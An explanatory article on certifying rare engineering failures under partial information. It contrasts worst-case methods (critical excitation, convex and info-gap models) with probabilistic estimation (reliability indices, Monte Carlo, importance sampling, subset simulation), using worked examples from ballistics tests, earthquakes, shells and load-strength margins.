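# Worst-case and probabilistic reasoning about rare failures under partial information

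## What it means to certify a rare failure with partial information

In reliability engineering, certifying a system means showing that it fails rarely enough for people to rely on it. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and bridge designers usually have to do this with only part of the information they need. For example, an engineer may know the range of speeds at which a part will run, and perhaps the average speed, but not how often each speed occurs.

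Engineers can certify a system against rare failures in three broad ways. Worst-case analysis checks the most damaging input in a stated set, without assigning it a probability. A probability estimate assumes a distribution for the inputs and calculates how often the system would fail. The third approach assumes only the known facts and computes the largest failure probability consistent with them. These methods can give answers that seem irreconcilable for the same system.

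### The certification problem

Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, state the task as a single inequality. The engineer must show that

P[G(X) ≥ a] ≤ ε

X stands for the inputs that vary in use, such as the load on a beam or the temperature of a part. G is the response function, which maps those inputs to the quantity that determines whether the system fails, such as the stress in the beam. The system fails when that quantity reaches or exceeds the safety limit a, that is, when G(X) ≥ a. P is the input distribution, which gives the probabilities of the inputs' possible values in use. The failure probability is therefore P[G(X) ≥ a], and the certification threshold ε is the largest acceptable failure probability.

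With full information, certifying a rare failure means calculating its probability and comparing it with a threshold. Suppose a structural member fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. The resistance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) calculate a failure probability of 2.67 × 10⁻³ for this case in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, which meets a threshold of 10⁻² but not one of 10⁻³. That result depends entirely on the two distributions, and Li and colleagues consider it almost impossible in practice to know the input distribution that completely.

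When an engineer knows P and G only in part, more than one combination of response function and input distribution can fit the known facts. All the combinations that fit form the admissible set, and each has its own failure probability. If the largest of these probabilities is at most ε, the engineer can certify the system. If the smallest exceeds ε, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, Owhadi and colleagues argue, the verdict should be "cannot decide", because some combinations in the set are safe and others are not.

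### Thresholds in use

How small ε must be depends on the field. The table's figure for civil aviation comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems meet its safety rules. The nuclear thresholds come from an international survey reported in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026). The figures for load-bearing structures come from *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023), which examines the European standards for such structures. The table also includes some figures that Owhadi and colleagues collected.

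| Field | Failure | Threshold | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil aviation | One catastrophic failure condition | On the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | FAA |
| Nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, by country | Gordon and colleagues |
| Nuclear safety systems (Canada, India, Romania) | No response when called upon | 10⁻³ per demand | Gordon and colleagues |
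| Buildings and other structures in Europe | Structural failure | About 7 × 10⁻⁵ over 50 years | Köhler and colleagues |
| Surface mining | Collapse of a soil embankment | 0.05 | Owhadi and colleagues |
| US environmental law | Extra cancer from lifetime exposure to a substance | 10⁻⁶ per lifetime | Owhadi and colleagues |

The period that a failure probability covers matters as much as the number itself. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour looks ten thousand times stricter than the 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year that many countries use for core damage, mostly because it is stated per hour rather than per year. An aircraft that flew without a break for a year at the aviation rate would have a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ of a given catastrophic failure condition, which is close to the reactor figure.

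The aviation figure comes from current FAA guidance, which was issued on 30 August 2024 to replace a 1988 version and is listed as active in FAA records. The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The threshold was therefore calculated from round numbers rather than measured, and test flights could not confirm it for a new aircraft because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years.

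The FAA, too, requires more than a low calculated probability. An applicant must also show that no single failure leads to catastrophe, and must assume that any single element can fail during a flight, however improbable that is. This worst-case requirement appears in the same document as the 10⁻⁹ probability threshold. Under the guidance, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is insufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

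Other fields treat their numerical criteria differently. Gordon and colleagues found that some countries set core-damage frequencies as limits and others as objectives, often 10⁻⁴ for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for new ones. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number. European structural codes set a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, which means a failure probability equal to the chance that a normal variable falls at least 3.8 standard deviations below its mean. Designers usually don't compute the index but apply standard safety factors that should achieve the target. Köhler and colleagues computed the index for 810 design cases and found that one of the permitted load rules gave values from 2.4 to 4.5, or failure probabilities from roughly 8 × 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. They warn that the absolute values depend on their modelling assumptions, but the spread means that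 obeying the code does not fix the failure probability of a particular beam.

Some rules set the threshold ε according to the stakes. Owhadi and colleagues give a formula for structures that multiplies 10⁻⁴ by the design life in years and by a factor for the type of structure, then divides by the number of people at risk. A bridge with a design life of 100 years and 1,000 people at risk gets 5 × 10⁻⁶, and a dam with the same figures gets 5 × 10⁻⁸. At the extreme, they cite the seismic design of nuclear plants, where ε is 0. A threshold of zero allows no probability of failure, so it requires worst-case analysis.

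### Variability and lack of knowledge

An engineer can be unsure whether a system will fail because its inputs vary from one use to the next (aleatory uncertainty) and because the engineer does not know exactly how they vary (epistemic uncertainty). In the inequality, P describes the variability, and epistemic uncertainty is about which P and which G belong there.

Li and colleagues distinguish variability, a property of the structure that no amount of data removes, from the observer's lack of knowledge, which shrinks as data come in. Wind load on a building involves both, because the wind varies and the engineer has only a limited set of historical records from which to describe how it varies.

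In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The classification can therefore change. For example, uncertainty about the thickness of a steel plate drawn blindly from a batch is aleatory, but it becomes epistemic once someone proposes to measure the plate. This definition seems more useful for certification, where the practical question is often whether another measurement could change the verdict.

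Both readings face a difficulty over what the failure probability means. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, note that engineers still disagree about this after more than fifty years of use. Some interpret it as a frequency, the average number of failures in a large group of similar structures, while others interpret it as a degree of belief based on the information available to the decision-maker. If the input distribution is unknown, an engineer who holds the frequency view is missing a fact about the world, whereas one who holds the belief view can account for the missing knowledge in the probability and still get a single number.

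### A steel ball and a steel plate

One small example from Owhadi and colleagues contains most of the dispute. At a test range at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), researchers fire steel balls 1.778 mm across at steel plates. Three inputs vary:

- the thickness of the plate, h, from 1.524 to 2.667 mm;
- the angle of impact, θ, from 0° (head-on) to 30°;
- the speed of the ball, v, from 2.1 to 2.8 km/s.

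The response is the area of the hole in square millimetres. The researchers fitted a formula for it to 56 experimental data points. The formula starts from the ballistic limit, the speed below which the ball makes no hole:

v_bl = 0.5794 × (h / (cos θ)^0.4482)^1.4004

Above that speed the area of the hole is

H = 10.3936 × (h / 1.778)^0.4757 × (cos θ)^1.0275 × (tanh(v / v_bl − 1))^0.4682

and at or below it H is zero. Owhadi and colleagues take the gunner's side, so failure means that the ball does not perforate the plate. (To match the inequality above, let G be −H and a be 0.)

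The gunner may have several kinds of information about the shots. The ranges rule out some inputs but leave open how often the rest occur. The gunner may also know a mean. If the holes average at least 5.5 mm², shots that leave no hole cannot be too common, because the other shots would have to make up the average. Other facts describe the shape of a distribution, for instance that half of all shots are faster than 2.45 km/s, or that the speeds follow a normal curve whose mean and spread are uncertain. Independence concerns how the inputs combine. If the thickness of the plate has no bearing on the speed of the ball, slow balls hit thick plates no more often than they would by chance.

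Other facts concern the response, since someone without the formula may still know how far each input can move the result. Here, changing the thickness while holding angle and speed fixed alters the hole's area by at most 8.86 mm². The corresponding limits are 4.17 mm² for angle and 7.20 mm² for speed. Test shots provide weaker evidence, because a run of successes makes a high failure probability unlikely but doesn't rule it out. All of these facts come from physical laws, experiments or expert judgment, and if any of them is wrong, a bound that relies on it may be wrong too.

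Suppose the formula is exact. Worst-case analysis then needs only the formula and the ranges of its inputs. For the thickest plate struck head-on, the ballistic limit is 2.289 km/s, and a ball may arrive at 2.1 km/s, below that limit, so failure is possible. The conclusion would be the same whether such shots made up a third of the total or one in a billion.

The gunner can get a failure probability by assuming that every combination of thickness, angle and speed within the ranges is equally likely. The probability is then 3.8%, which is small because failures occur only in one corner of the ranges. By the formula, the ball goes through any plate thinner than about 2.35 mm at every permitted speed and angle.

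Suppose instead that the gunner doesn't assume a distribution and uses only the ranges, the independence of the three inputs, and the fact that the mean area of the hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². A numerical search through the distributions that fit these facts gives a largest failure probability of 37.9%.

The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Worst-case analysis determines whether the ball can ever fail to perforate. The 3.8% is how often it fails if all permitted inputs are equally likely, and the 37.9% is the highest failure rate possible given the ranges, independence and the mean. Equal likelihood gives a mean hole of 6.58 mm², which fits the gunner's facts, so it is one of the many distributions the search covers. Owhadi and colleagues insist that the gap between such a bound and 3.8% does not mean the method is loose. No smaller bound follows from the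 same facts, so only more information can lower it.

The choice of question matters once someone sets a threshold. If the gunner accepts a failure probability of up to 10%, an engineer who demands that failure be impossible still rejects the gun, while one who assumes equal likelihood calculates 3.8% and accepts it. The bound doesn't settle whether the gun meets the threshold. The facts also fit a gun that makes the same 6.58 mm² hole with every shot and never fails, so the failure probability could be anywhere from zero to 37.9%. Accepting the gun because of the 3.8% figure requires some reason to think that the inputs are spread evenly, and that doesn't follow from the ranges, independence or the mean.

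## The case for worst-case analysis

Supporters of worst-case analysis think that engineers often have no good reason to assume a distribution, such as the even spread that gave the gun its 3.8%. They would rather include in the set every input that the known facts allow and design the system so that none of them makes it fail. If this works, the failure probability is zero under every input distribution confined to the set, so engineers don't need to find out which distribution is true.

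The gunner could also use worst-case analysis to work out how fast the ball needs to be. The hardest target under the formula is the thickest plate tilted to 30°, which stops any ball slower than about 2.51 km/s. If the gunner could guarantee a speed slightly above that, instead of 2.1 km/s, no permitted shot would fail.

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, has made the most sustained case for this approach. In *A Non-Probabilistic Concept of Reliability* (1994), he notes that engineers usually pick the form of a probability distribution first, such as a normal curve, and then fit its mean and spread to data. Nearly all the data come from typical events, so the fitted curve can be accurate near the mean and wrong in the tail, where the failures are. For a pressurised tube, he calculates that an error too small to notice in the data can make failure ten times as likely as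 the designer intended.

In some problems, checking the probability distribution is impractical. *Convex Models of Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 1994) describes instruments that measure plutonium dust in a worker's lungs from the X-rays that reach a detector outside the body. About a centimetre of tissue halves the radiation, so the same amount of plutonium can give readings that differ by orders of magnitude depending on where it lies. Its location depends on the person's anatomy and surroundings, and verifying a probability model of it would be an enormous task. The designer can instead require the instrument to work for every arrangement of plutonium in a stated set.

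### The worst earthquake

Rudolf Drenick, a professor at the Polytechnic Institute of Brooklyn, applied this reasoning to earthquakes at a time when engineers were moving towards probabilistic models of ground motion. In *Model-Free Design of Aseismic Structures* (1970), he proposed designing a structure for the ground motion that would affect it most severely, later known as the critical excitation. A worst earthquake exists only if strength is limited in some way, so Drenick capped the energy of the motion. He also assumed that the structure responds linearly (twice the shaking gives twice the movement) and that its peak response is what matters.

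These assumptions make the worst case easy to calculate. Let u(τ) be the ground acceleration at time τ, and let h(s) be the movement that remains s seconds after a single sharp knock. The response at time t adds up the remains of all earlier shaking:

x(t) = ∫ h(t − τ) u(τ) dτ

If the energy ∫u² dτ is at most E, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

|x(t)| ≤ √E × √(∫h² ds)

Only a motion shaped like h reversed in time reaches this limit. After a knock, a building sways at its natural frequency and gradually comes to rest, so its critical excitation is shaking at that frequency that grows until the building's response peaks. The worst earthquake is therefore different for each building.

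For a simple oscillator with natural frequency ω (in radians per second) and damping ratio ζ, the limit works out at √(E / 4ζω³). Realistic values of E are available from past earthquakes. Takewaki, in *Towards narrowing unexpected issues in future earthquakes*, lists 20 recorded ground motions, of which the strongest by this measure, from Kobe in 1995, had an energy of 52.4 m²/s³. A five-storey building might sway with a period of 0.5 seconds and have 5% damping. No ground motion with the energy of the Kobe record could then move it by more than 36 cm, if it stayed elastic. (A real building would probably yield before that, and the linear formula would no longer apply.)

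### Convex models

Drenick's energy cap is one way to define a set of inputs. Ben-Haim and Isaac Elishakoff developed a general method in a 1990 book, using what they called convex models. A set of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Ben-Haim describes several kinds, and an engineer chooses among them according to the information at hand:

| Limit on | The set contains | Example |
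| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | Every u(t) with ∫u² dt ≤ E | Ground motion in an earthquake |
| Envelope | Every g(x) with g₁(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g₂(x) | Warping in one stretch of a beam |
| Slope | Every r(t) that never falls as it goes from r₁ to r₂ | Heat from a reactor fuel element during a transient |
| Spectrum | Every u whose strength at each frequency stays between two curves | Ground motion, or dents in a thin shell |

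Convex sets are convenient because a linear response takes its largest value at the edge of a convex set, so the engineer doesn't have to search the interior. Convexity also tends to arise naturally. If an uncertain process is the average of many small processes drawn from one set, the possible averages come to fill a convex set, whatever the shape of the original.

### The weakest shell

Thin-walled cylinders can carry heavy loads for their weight. A sheet of paper rolled and taped into a tube can hold up several heavy books. But small dents drastically weaken such shells, and surveys of the dents on real shells are scarce and expensive. Ben-Haim asks how much deviation from the ideal shape a manufacturer can allow if every shell must carry a load λ.

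Suppose the manufacturer knows only the tolerance η̂, meaning that the wall is nowhere more than η̂ away from its intended position. The convex model is then every shape within that tolerance. For small deviations η, the load at which the shell buckles is

Ψ = Ψ₀ + ∬ η S

where Ψ₀ is the buckling load of the ideal shell, and S is the effect on the buckling load of moving the wall outwards at a given point. The integral runs over the whole surface. To weaken the shell as much as possible, the wall must lie a full η̂ inwards wherever S is positive and a full η̂ outwards wherever S is negative. The buckling load of the weakest shell is therefore

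μ(η̂) = Ψ₀ − η̂ ∬ |S|

The design is acceptable if μ(η̂) is greater than λ. As an invented example, suppose the ideal shell buckles at 100 kN, ∬|S| is 40 kN per millimetre, and the required load is 70 kN. The tolerance must then be tighter than 0.75 mm. At a tolerance of 0.5 mm, the weakest shell buckles at 80 kN, which leaves a margin of 10 kN.

Ben-Haim claims only that every shell within the tolerance can carry the load. He insists that the margin does not measure likelihood. The weakest shell might be one in ten or one in a billion, and he thinks guessing which "would be deceptive and could be dangerous".

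The calculation has two searches, one for the shape that weakens the shell most and one for the loosest tolerance at which the shell still survives that shape. Engineers call this pairing "optimization and anti-optimization". According to *Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2018), robust control and robust optimization rest on the same worst-case principle, and many engineers adopt it when they need high reliability.

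The worst input can be hard to find. A structure may have 20 uncertain properties, each with a known range. If increasing any one of them always makes the response worse or always makes it better, the engineer can find the worst case by checking every combination of end points, about a million cases. Takewaki points out that this method can fail when the response rises and falls within a range, because the worst case may then lie between the end points. An engineer who misses it could approve an unsafe design.

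### Similar inputs, different outputs

Ben-Haim's 1994 paper on reliability also contains a theorem about probabilistic and convex models that look almost the same. N inputs act on a linear system for a time t. One engineer treats them as random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Another assumes no probabilities but caps the total energy of the inputs at Nσ²t, the average energy of the first engineer's noise. Ben-Haim shows that

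largest response under the energy cap = √(Nt) × standard deviation of the response to noise

The unit of time here has to be the interval over which the noise stays correlated, which Ben-Haim leaves implicit. Nt is then roughly the number of independent input values. If a single input takes a new value every tenth of a second for 20 seconds, Nt is 200, and the largest response is about 14 times the standard deviation. The two differ because random pushes mostly cancel one another, while under the worst input in the convex set every push adds to the last.

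Ben-Haim takes this as a warning to designers who use the noise model, since they will accept structures that some inputs of ordinary energy could break. But the theorem doesn't show which model is better. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that the response is 14 standard deviations above its mean at a given moment is about 10⁻⁴⁵. An engineer with good reason to use the noise model could reasonably call the convex design a waste of material.

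### Info-gap robustness

An engineer who uses a single set has to decide in advance how large it is. Ben-Haim (1998), in *Reliability of Vibrating Structures With Uncertain Inputs*, avoids this with what he calls an information-gap or info-gap model. The engineer starts from a best estimate ũ of the uncertain quantity and surrounds it with nested sets U(α, ũ), which grow as the radius α grows. Nobody needs to know the true radius. The robustness of a design is

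α̂ = the largest α for which every u in U(α, ũ) gives acceptable performance

In the shell example, the best estimate is the ideal shape and the radius is the tolerance, so the robustness is 0.75 mm. A designer can compare two designs by asking which tolerates the larger error in the estimate.

Ben-Haim proves that robustness never falls when the failure threshold rises, so a designer can usually increase it with a stronger and costlier structure. Takewaki illustrates the opposite case with a building whose damping is uncertain. If the building only just meets its requirement when the damping equals the best estimate, its robustness is zero. This is a useful warning about designs that engineers have optimised for their best estimate.

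To judge how much robustness is enough, Ben-Haim suggests comparing α̂ with a typical quantity of the same kind. For a vibrating structure, he divides α̂ by the force that accompanies an ordinary oscillation. A ratio far below 1 means that small disturbances can cause failure, and a ratio far above 1 means that only unusually large ones can. He concedes that this calibration is subjective, but says the same of probabilistic reliability.

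The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has attacked info-gap theory in a series of papers since 2007, calling it "voodoo decision theory". His main objection is that the measure is local. It describes what happens near the best estimate, but Ben-Haim recommends it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be far from the truth.

For example, suppose engineers estimate that the ground will shake at 2 Hz. Design A fails at every frequency above 3 Hz, and design B fails only between 2.8 and 2.9 Hz. Info-gap analysis ranks A higher because its robustness is 1 Hz, compared with 0.8 Hz for B. But if the estimate is badly wrong and the ground shakes at 6 Hz, only A collapses.

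Defenders of the theory reply that the estimate is still the best one available, and that it helps to know how wrong it can be before the design fails. That seems right, but α̂ measures how much error a design can tolerate, not how much error the engineers have actually made. When they have little idea how large their error is, a ranking by α̂ is weak evidence that one design is safer than another.

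Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is a special case of maximin, the rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Ben-Haim has denied that his method is a worst-case analysis in this sense. He argues that there may be no worst outcome if the uncertainty has no known limit, and that his aim is to meet a requirement under as much uncertainty as possible rather than to get the best result from the worst case. Sniedovich is correct on the mathematics. If each pair of a design and a radius α scores α when every input in the set is acceptable, and minus infinity otherwise, the most robust design is the maximin choice. Ben-Haim's reply does identify a practical difference, since the engineer fixes the requirement and solves for the size of the set instead of the reverse.

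### Pessimism

The most common complaint about worst-case analysis is that it treats a very unlikely combination of inputs like any other. Owhadi and colleagues note that Drenick himself conceded that a design based on critical excitation could be "far too pessimistic to be practical". They explain that the worst ground motion puts all its energy into the structure's resonant frequencies. If the parts of the motion vary independently, that happens only if a great many of them line up by chance.

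Worst-case analysis can be very wasteful. Suppose a system fails only if 20 independent components are all in poor condition, which each is a tenth of the time. The failure probability is 10⁻²⁰, well below any threshold in use, but an engineer using worst-case analysis would still reject the system. Designing against that failure uses money that could have gone toward reducing a more likely danger.

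For earthquakes the problem seems milder. In *Aseismic Design by Way of Critical Excitation*, Drenick (1973) found that the critical excitation of various simple elastic structures produced responses only twice as severe as those produced by some recorded ground motions. When he also allowed motions made by adding records together, the factor fell to 1.3. He thought such factors were consistent with ordinary structural practice.

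Two differences help explain why Drenick's factor of two is far below the factor of 14 in the noise example. Real earthquakes concentrate their energy in certain frequencies, and Drenick compared peaks with peaks, whereas the theorem compares a maximum with one standard deviation. His result is good evidence that critical excitation is not absurdly severe for simple elastic structures, but it doesn't apply to systems with many unrelated inputs, such as the 20 components.

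Drenick and others also tried to make the method less severe. In the 1970s they developed "subcritical excitation", which, as Takewaki recounts, restricts the set of ground motions considered to combinations of recorded ones. By 1977 Drenick was recommending that engineers combine worst-case and probabilistic analysis, though he still thought the data on extreme shaking were too scarce to predict very small failure probabilities reliably.

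### Where the set ends

A second objection is that worst-case analysts criticise others for assuming a distribution that nobody can check, but must themselves decide where the set stops, and the answer can depend heavily on that decision. The five-storey building could move by up to 36 cm under the energy of the Kobe record, but by less than 5 cm under that of the weakest record in the same list, from Seattle in 1949. The limit can also differ between the two horizontal directions of one record. At Los Gatos, in the Californian earthquake of 1989, the north–south motion had an energy of 49.5 m²/s³ and the east–west motion 19.4 m²/s³, which give limits of 35 and 22 cm.

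Ben-Haim admits that a convex model goes beyond the data, since it contains infinitely many functions and the observations are finite. He thinks convex and probabilistic models should be compared by how strong their assumptions are. An energy cap is arguably a weaker assumption than a complete probability distribution, because it doesn't specify the relative frequency of events below the cap. But a convex model capped at the largest earthquake on record excludes any larger one, whereas a probability model gives larger ones a small chance.

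Such exclusions have gone wrong in practice. The Tohoku earthquake of 2011 sent two or more separate wave trains through some areas, and most of the ground motions along the coast lasted over two minutes. Researchers had studied repeated shaking of this kind mainly in theory. Takewaki observes that engineers have long upgraded their design codes after each disaster, and argues that repeating this will never solve the underlying problem. Engineers who take a limit from past records are in effect judging that nothing worse is likely enough to matter.

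Engineers can at least make that judgement explicit. Ben-Haim considers a case in which they know how often earthquakes exceed any given energy but know little about the form of the shaking. They first find the energy below which even the worst motion causes no failure. The failure probability is then at most the chance that an earthquake exceeds that energy. If one earthquake in a thousand does, no more than one in a thousand can cause failure. To certify the structure at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ this way, they would need to know the energy that only one earthquake in a million exceeds. They would still have to estimate the tail of a distribution, but for a single quantity instead of a whole waveform.

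### Where the approach is strongest

Worst-case analysis is harder to dismiss as pessimistic when an opponent chooses the input. The 3.8% failure rate for the steel ball assumes that thick, tilted plates turn up no more often than others. An opponent who knows the formula and wants to stop the ball will use the thickest plate at 30° every time, and if the speeds remain evenly spread, 58% of the shots will fail. An opponent can also change tactics once the defender relies on past frequencies, which makes them a poor guide here.

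The case for worst-case analysis is also stronger when something real enforces the limits of the set. If an inspector measures every shell and scraps those outside the tolerance, the shells in service are all within the 0.75 mm limit, apart from measurement errors. Similarly, a tank can hold no more than its volume. Takewaki suggests that the energy a fault radiates in an earthquake may also have a physical bound, but engineers would still have to estimate it.

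Finally, the approach is strong when a proof covers every input. Drenick's inequality applies to infinitely many ground motions, including all those that nobody has recorded, which no programme of tests could do. Such a proof also doesn't require knowing how the inputs depend on one another. However, it applies only to the response function in the model, so an engineer must show separately that the real structure behaves in the same way. The shell formula holds for small deviations, and the earthquake formula for a structure that responds linearly.

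## The case for estimating a failure probability

Nearly every system fails under some input that nobody can rule out. Birds can stop all the engines of an airliner at once, and next winter's storm can be stronger than any on record. If an engineer includes every such input in the set a design must survive, every design fails the worst-case check, and the check can't help choose between them. Supporters of probability estimates conclude that engineers should estimate how often a system fails. Engineers can then compare the estimate with a threshold, add it to other risks and weigh it against the cost of making failures rarer.

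### Load and strength

Suppose a part fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength varies from part to part and is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The load is also normal, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.75, and the two are independent. The margin, strength minus load, is then normal too:

mean = 10 − 4 = 6

standard deviation = √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25

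The part fails when the margin drops below zero, which is 6/1.25 = 4.8 standard deviations below its mean. The reliability index is therefore 4.8, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The European structural target for the index is 3.8.

A worst-case analyst has to decide how weak a part and how heavy a load to allow for. At three standard deviations, the weakest part has a strength of 7 and the heaviest load is 6.25, so the design passes. At four, the strength is 6 and the load is 7, so it fails. The result changes at about 3.4 standard deviations, and nothing about the part makes three a better choice than four. The combination that causes the failure at four (a strength of 6 or less with a load of 7 or more) occurs about once in a billion times.

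The probability also helps show whether a change is worth making. Raising the mean strength to 10.5 lifts the reliability index to 5.2 and cuts the failure probability to 1 × 10⁻⁷, about an eighth of what it was. The stronger part still fails the check at four standard deviations, so the result of that check doesn't change. If the load comes once a year and a failure would cost $1 billion, the expected loss falls from about $790 to $100 a year, and the extra strength is worth up to about $35,000 over 50 years. The engineer could instead reduce the load's standard deviation to 0.5, which would cut the failure probability to 4 × 10⁻⁸ and be the better choice if it costs no more.

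Failure probabilities can also be added. If a plant has 1,000 of these parts, the chance that at least one fails in a year is at most 8 × 10⁻⁴, even if the failures are connected. Worst-case verdicts on the 1,000 parts can't be combined in a comparable way.

Ben-Haim's objection to fitted curves applies to both of these normal distributions, but stopping a worst-case check at three standard deviations is also a judgement about the tail. Engineers often have decent grounds for choosing a distribution, such as long records of similar loads, and ignoring those grounds would waste information. Some decision theorists make the stronger claim that a rational agent always has a probability to act on, however little they know, but the practical case for estimating one doesn't depend on that.

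### Monte Carlo simulation

Most response functions are more complicated than strength minus load. One shortcut, the first-order reliability method, finds the most probable combination of inputs that causes failure and treats the boundary between safe and failing inputs as flat around it. The method is exact in the example because the boundary there is flat. Its estimate can be badly wrong if the boundary curves sharply or the system can fail in several unrelated ways.

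Plain Monte Carlo simulation avoids that problem. A computer draws N inputs at random from the input distribution, calculates the response to each and reports the fraction that fail. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, call it the most robust method because it assumes nothing about the response function. They give its relative error, for a failure probability p, as

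√((1 − p) / (Np)), or about 1/√(Np) when p is small

The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with 500 uncertain inputs needs no more runs than a model with two. But the number of runs needed rises as p falls. For the steel ball, where p is 3.8%, about 2,500 simulated shots give an error of 10%. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states that, in general, a probability of about 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² runs for the same accuracy. At 10⁻⁶ that is 10⁸ runs, which would take 190 years on one computer at a minute per run. Stopping early doesn't help, because after a million runs of the load-and-strength example there is still a 45% chance of having seen no failure.

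### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing failures far more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. In the load-and-strength example it works as follows:

1. Find the most probable way to fail. Here it is a strength and a load that both equal 6.16.
2. Draw strengths and loads from normal curves centred on 6.16, with the same standard deviations as before. About half of the draws now fail.
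3. Give each failure a weight f(x)/q(x), where f is its probability density under the real input distribution and q its density under the shifted one. A draw at exactly 6.16 for both gets a weight of about 10⁻⁵.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the total number of draws.

The weights cancel the bias, so the average is correct. About 550 draws give 10% accuracy, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need about 126 million.

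The saving depends on choosing q well. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, prove that a single draw from the ideal q gives the exact answer, but the formula for that q contains the failure probability itself. They also warn that a poor q can produce a larger error than plain Monte Carlo. Most current methods therefore start with a rough q and improve it as they find failures. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), one popular method of this kind converges quickly for moderately small probabilities but deteriorates for extremely small ones, because the curves it draws from have thin tails.

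An assessor also needs to know how far the estimate could be off. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence after a finite number of runs. The researchers tested it on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a band of heights. They trained a model to find the starting conditions that lead to failure, then took 15% of their draws from that region and 85% from the original distribution, which keeps every draw's weight at or below 1/0.85, or about 1.18. With a million runs each, their method gave an upper limit of 0.0138 and plain sampling gave 0.0143. A separate simulation of 10⁸ runs put the true value at about 0.0137.

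The trained model missed some of the failures, but the limit didn't depend on finding them all because most draws still came from the original distribution. The gain was larger in a cruise-control test, where the gap between the limit and the true value shrank roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N. But both tests had failure probabilities near 1%, so they are weak evidence about how the method performs at 10⁻⁶.

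### Splitting

Importance sampling requires knowing roughly where the failures are. Splitting, which engineers usually call subset simulation, finds them in stages by treating a rare failure as a chain of fairly common events, each closer to failure than the last.

In the example, the computer first draws 1,000 pairs of strength and load and picks out the tenth with the smallest margins. These all have margins below about 4.4. From each of them it takes a series of small random steps, favouring inputs that the original distribution makes more probable and rejecting any step that brings the margin back above 4.4. This produces a fresh set of 1,000 pairs, all from the worst tenth of the distribution. The computer then picks out the worst tenth of those, which have margins below about 3.1, and continues in the same way. The next limits are roughly 2.1, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.06. About 79% of the pairs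 with margins below 0.06 have margins below zero, so the failure probability is

(1/10)⁶ × 0.79 = 7.9 × 10⁻⁷

Each stage adds error. If the pairs were independent, six stages of 1,000 runs would give a relative error of about 23%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 32,000 runs in total. In practice more runs are needed, because each step starts from the one before and neighbouring pairs are therefore similar, but the total is still a tiny fraction of 10⁸.

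Splitting can miss failures entirely. Kinnear and DiazDelaO examine a system that fails if a first input exceeds 4 or a second exceeds 5, where both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first failure has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the second about 3 × 10⁻⁷. But the response worsens quickly at first as the second input rises, and barely changes with the first input until just before failure. The early stages therefore tend to keep draws with a high second input. If a run loses every draw heading toward the more likely failure, its estimate will be about a hundredth of the true probability.

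When Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran a method closely related to splitting 100 times on this system, the estimates fell into two groups, depending on whether the run had found the more common failure. An engineer who repeats the simulation might notice the disagreement. But on a harder system in the same paper, almost every run is likely to miss the main failure region, so repeating the simulation would give false reassurance. Their own method marks the regions it has explored and starts new searches elsewhere.

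In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) address the same weakness by combining splitting with importance sampling and following several groups of draws at once. On a problem with three separate failure regions and a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻³, they report a relative error of about 0.03, against 0.73 for an earlier splitting method. Part of that gap arises because their method used six times as many draws per stage. With the same number, its error was about 0.16.

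### Surrogates and conservative estimates

Even a few thousand runs can be too many if one run of the full model takes a day. Engineers then fit a surrogate, a formula or neural network that approximates the full model, to a small number of runs. They can evaluate the surrogate millions of times with little computation. Renganathan and Booth use each run of the full model both to improve the surrogate and to estimate the failure probability, and aim to use hundreds of runs where other methods take thousands.

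The surrogate may classify an input as safe when the full model would fail. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews ways to prevent this and notes that certification authorities need more than a guarantee that the estimate will be right after infinitely many runs. They would want an estimate that errs on the high side.

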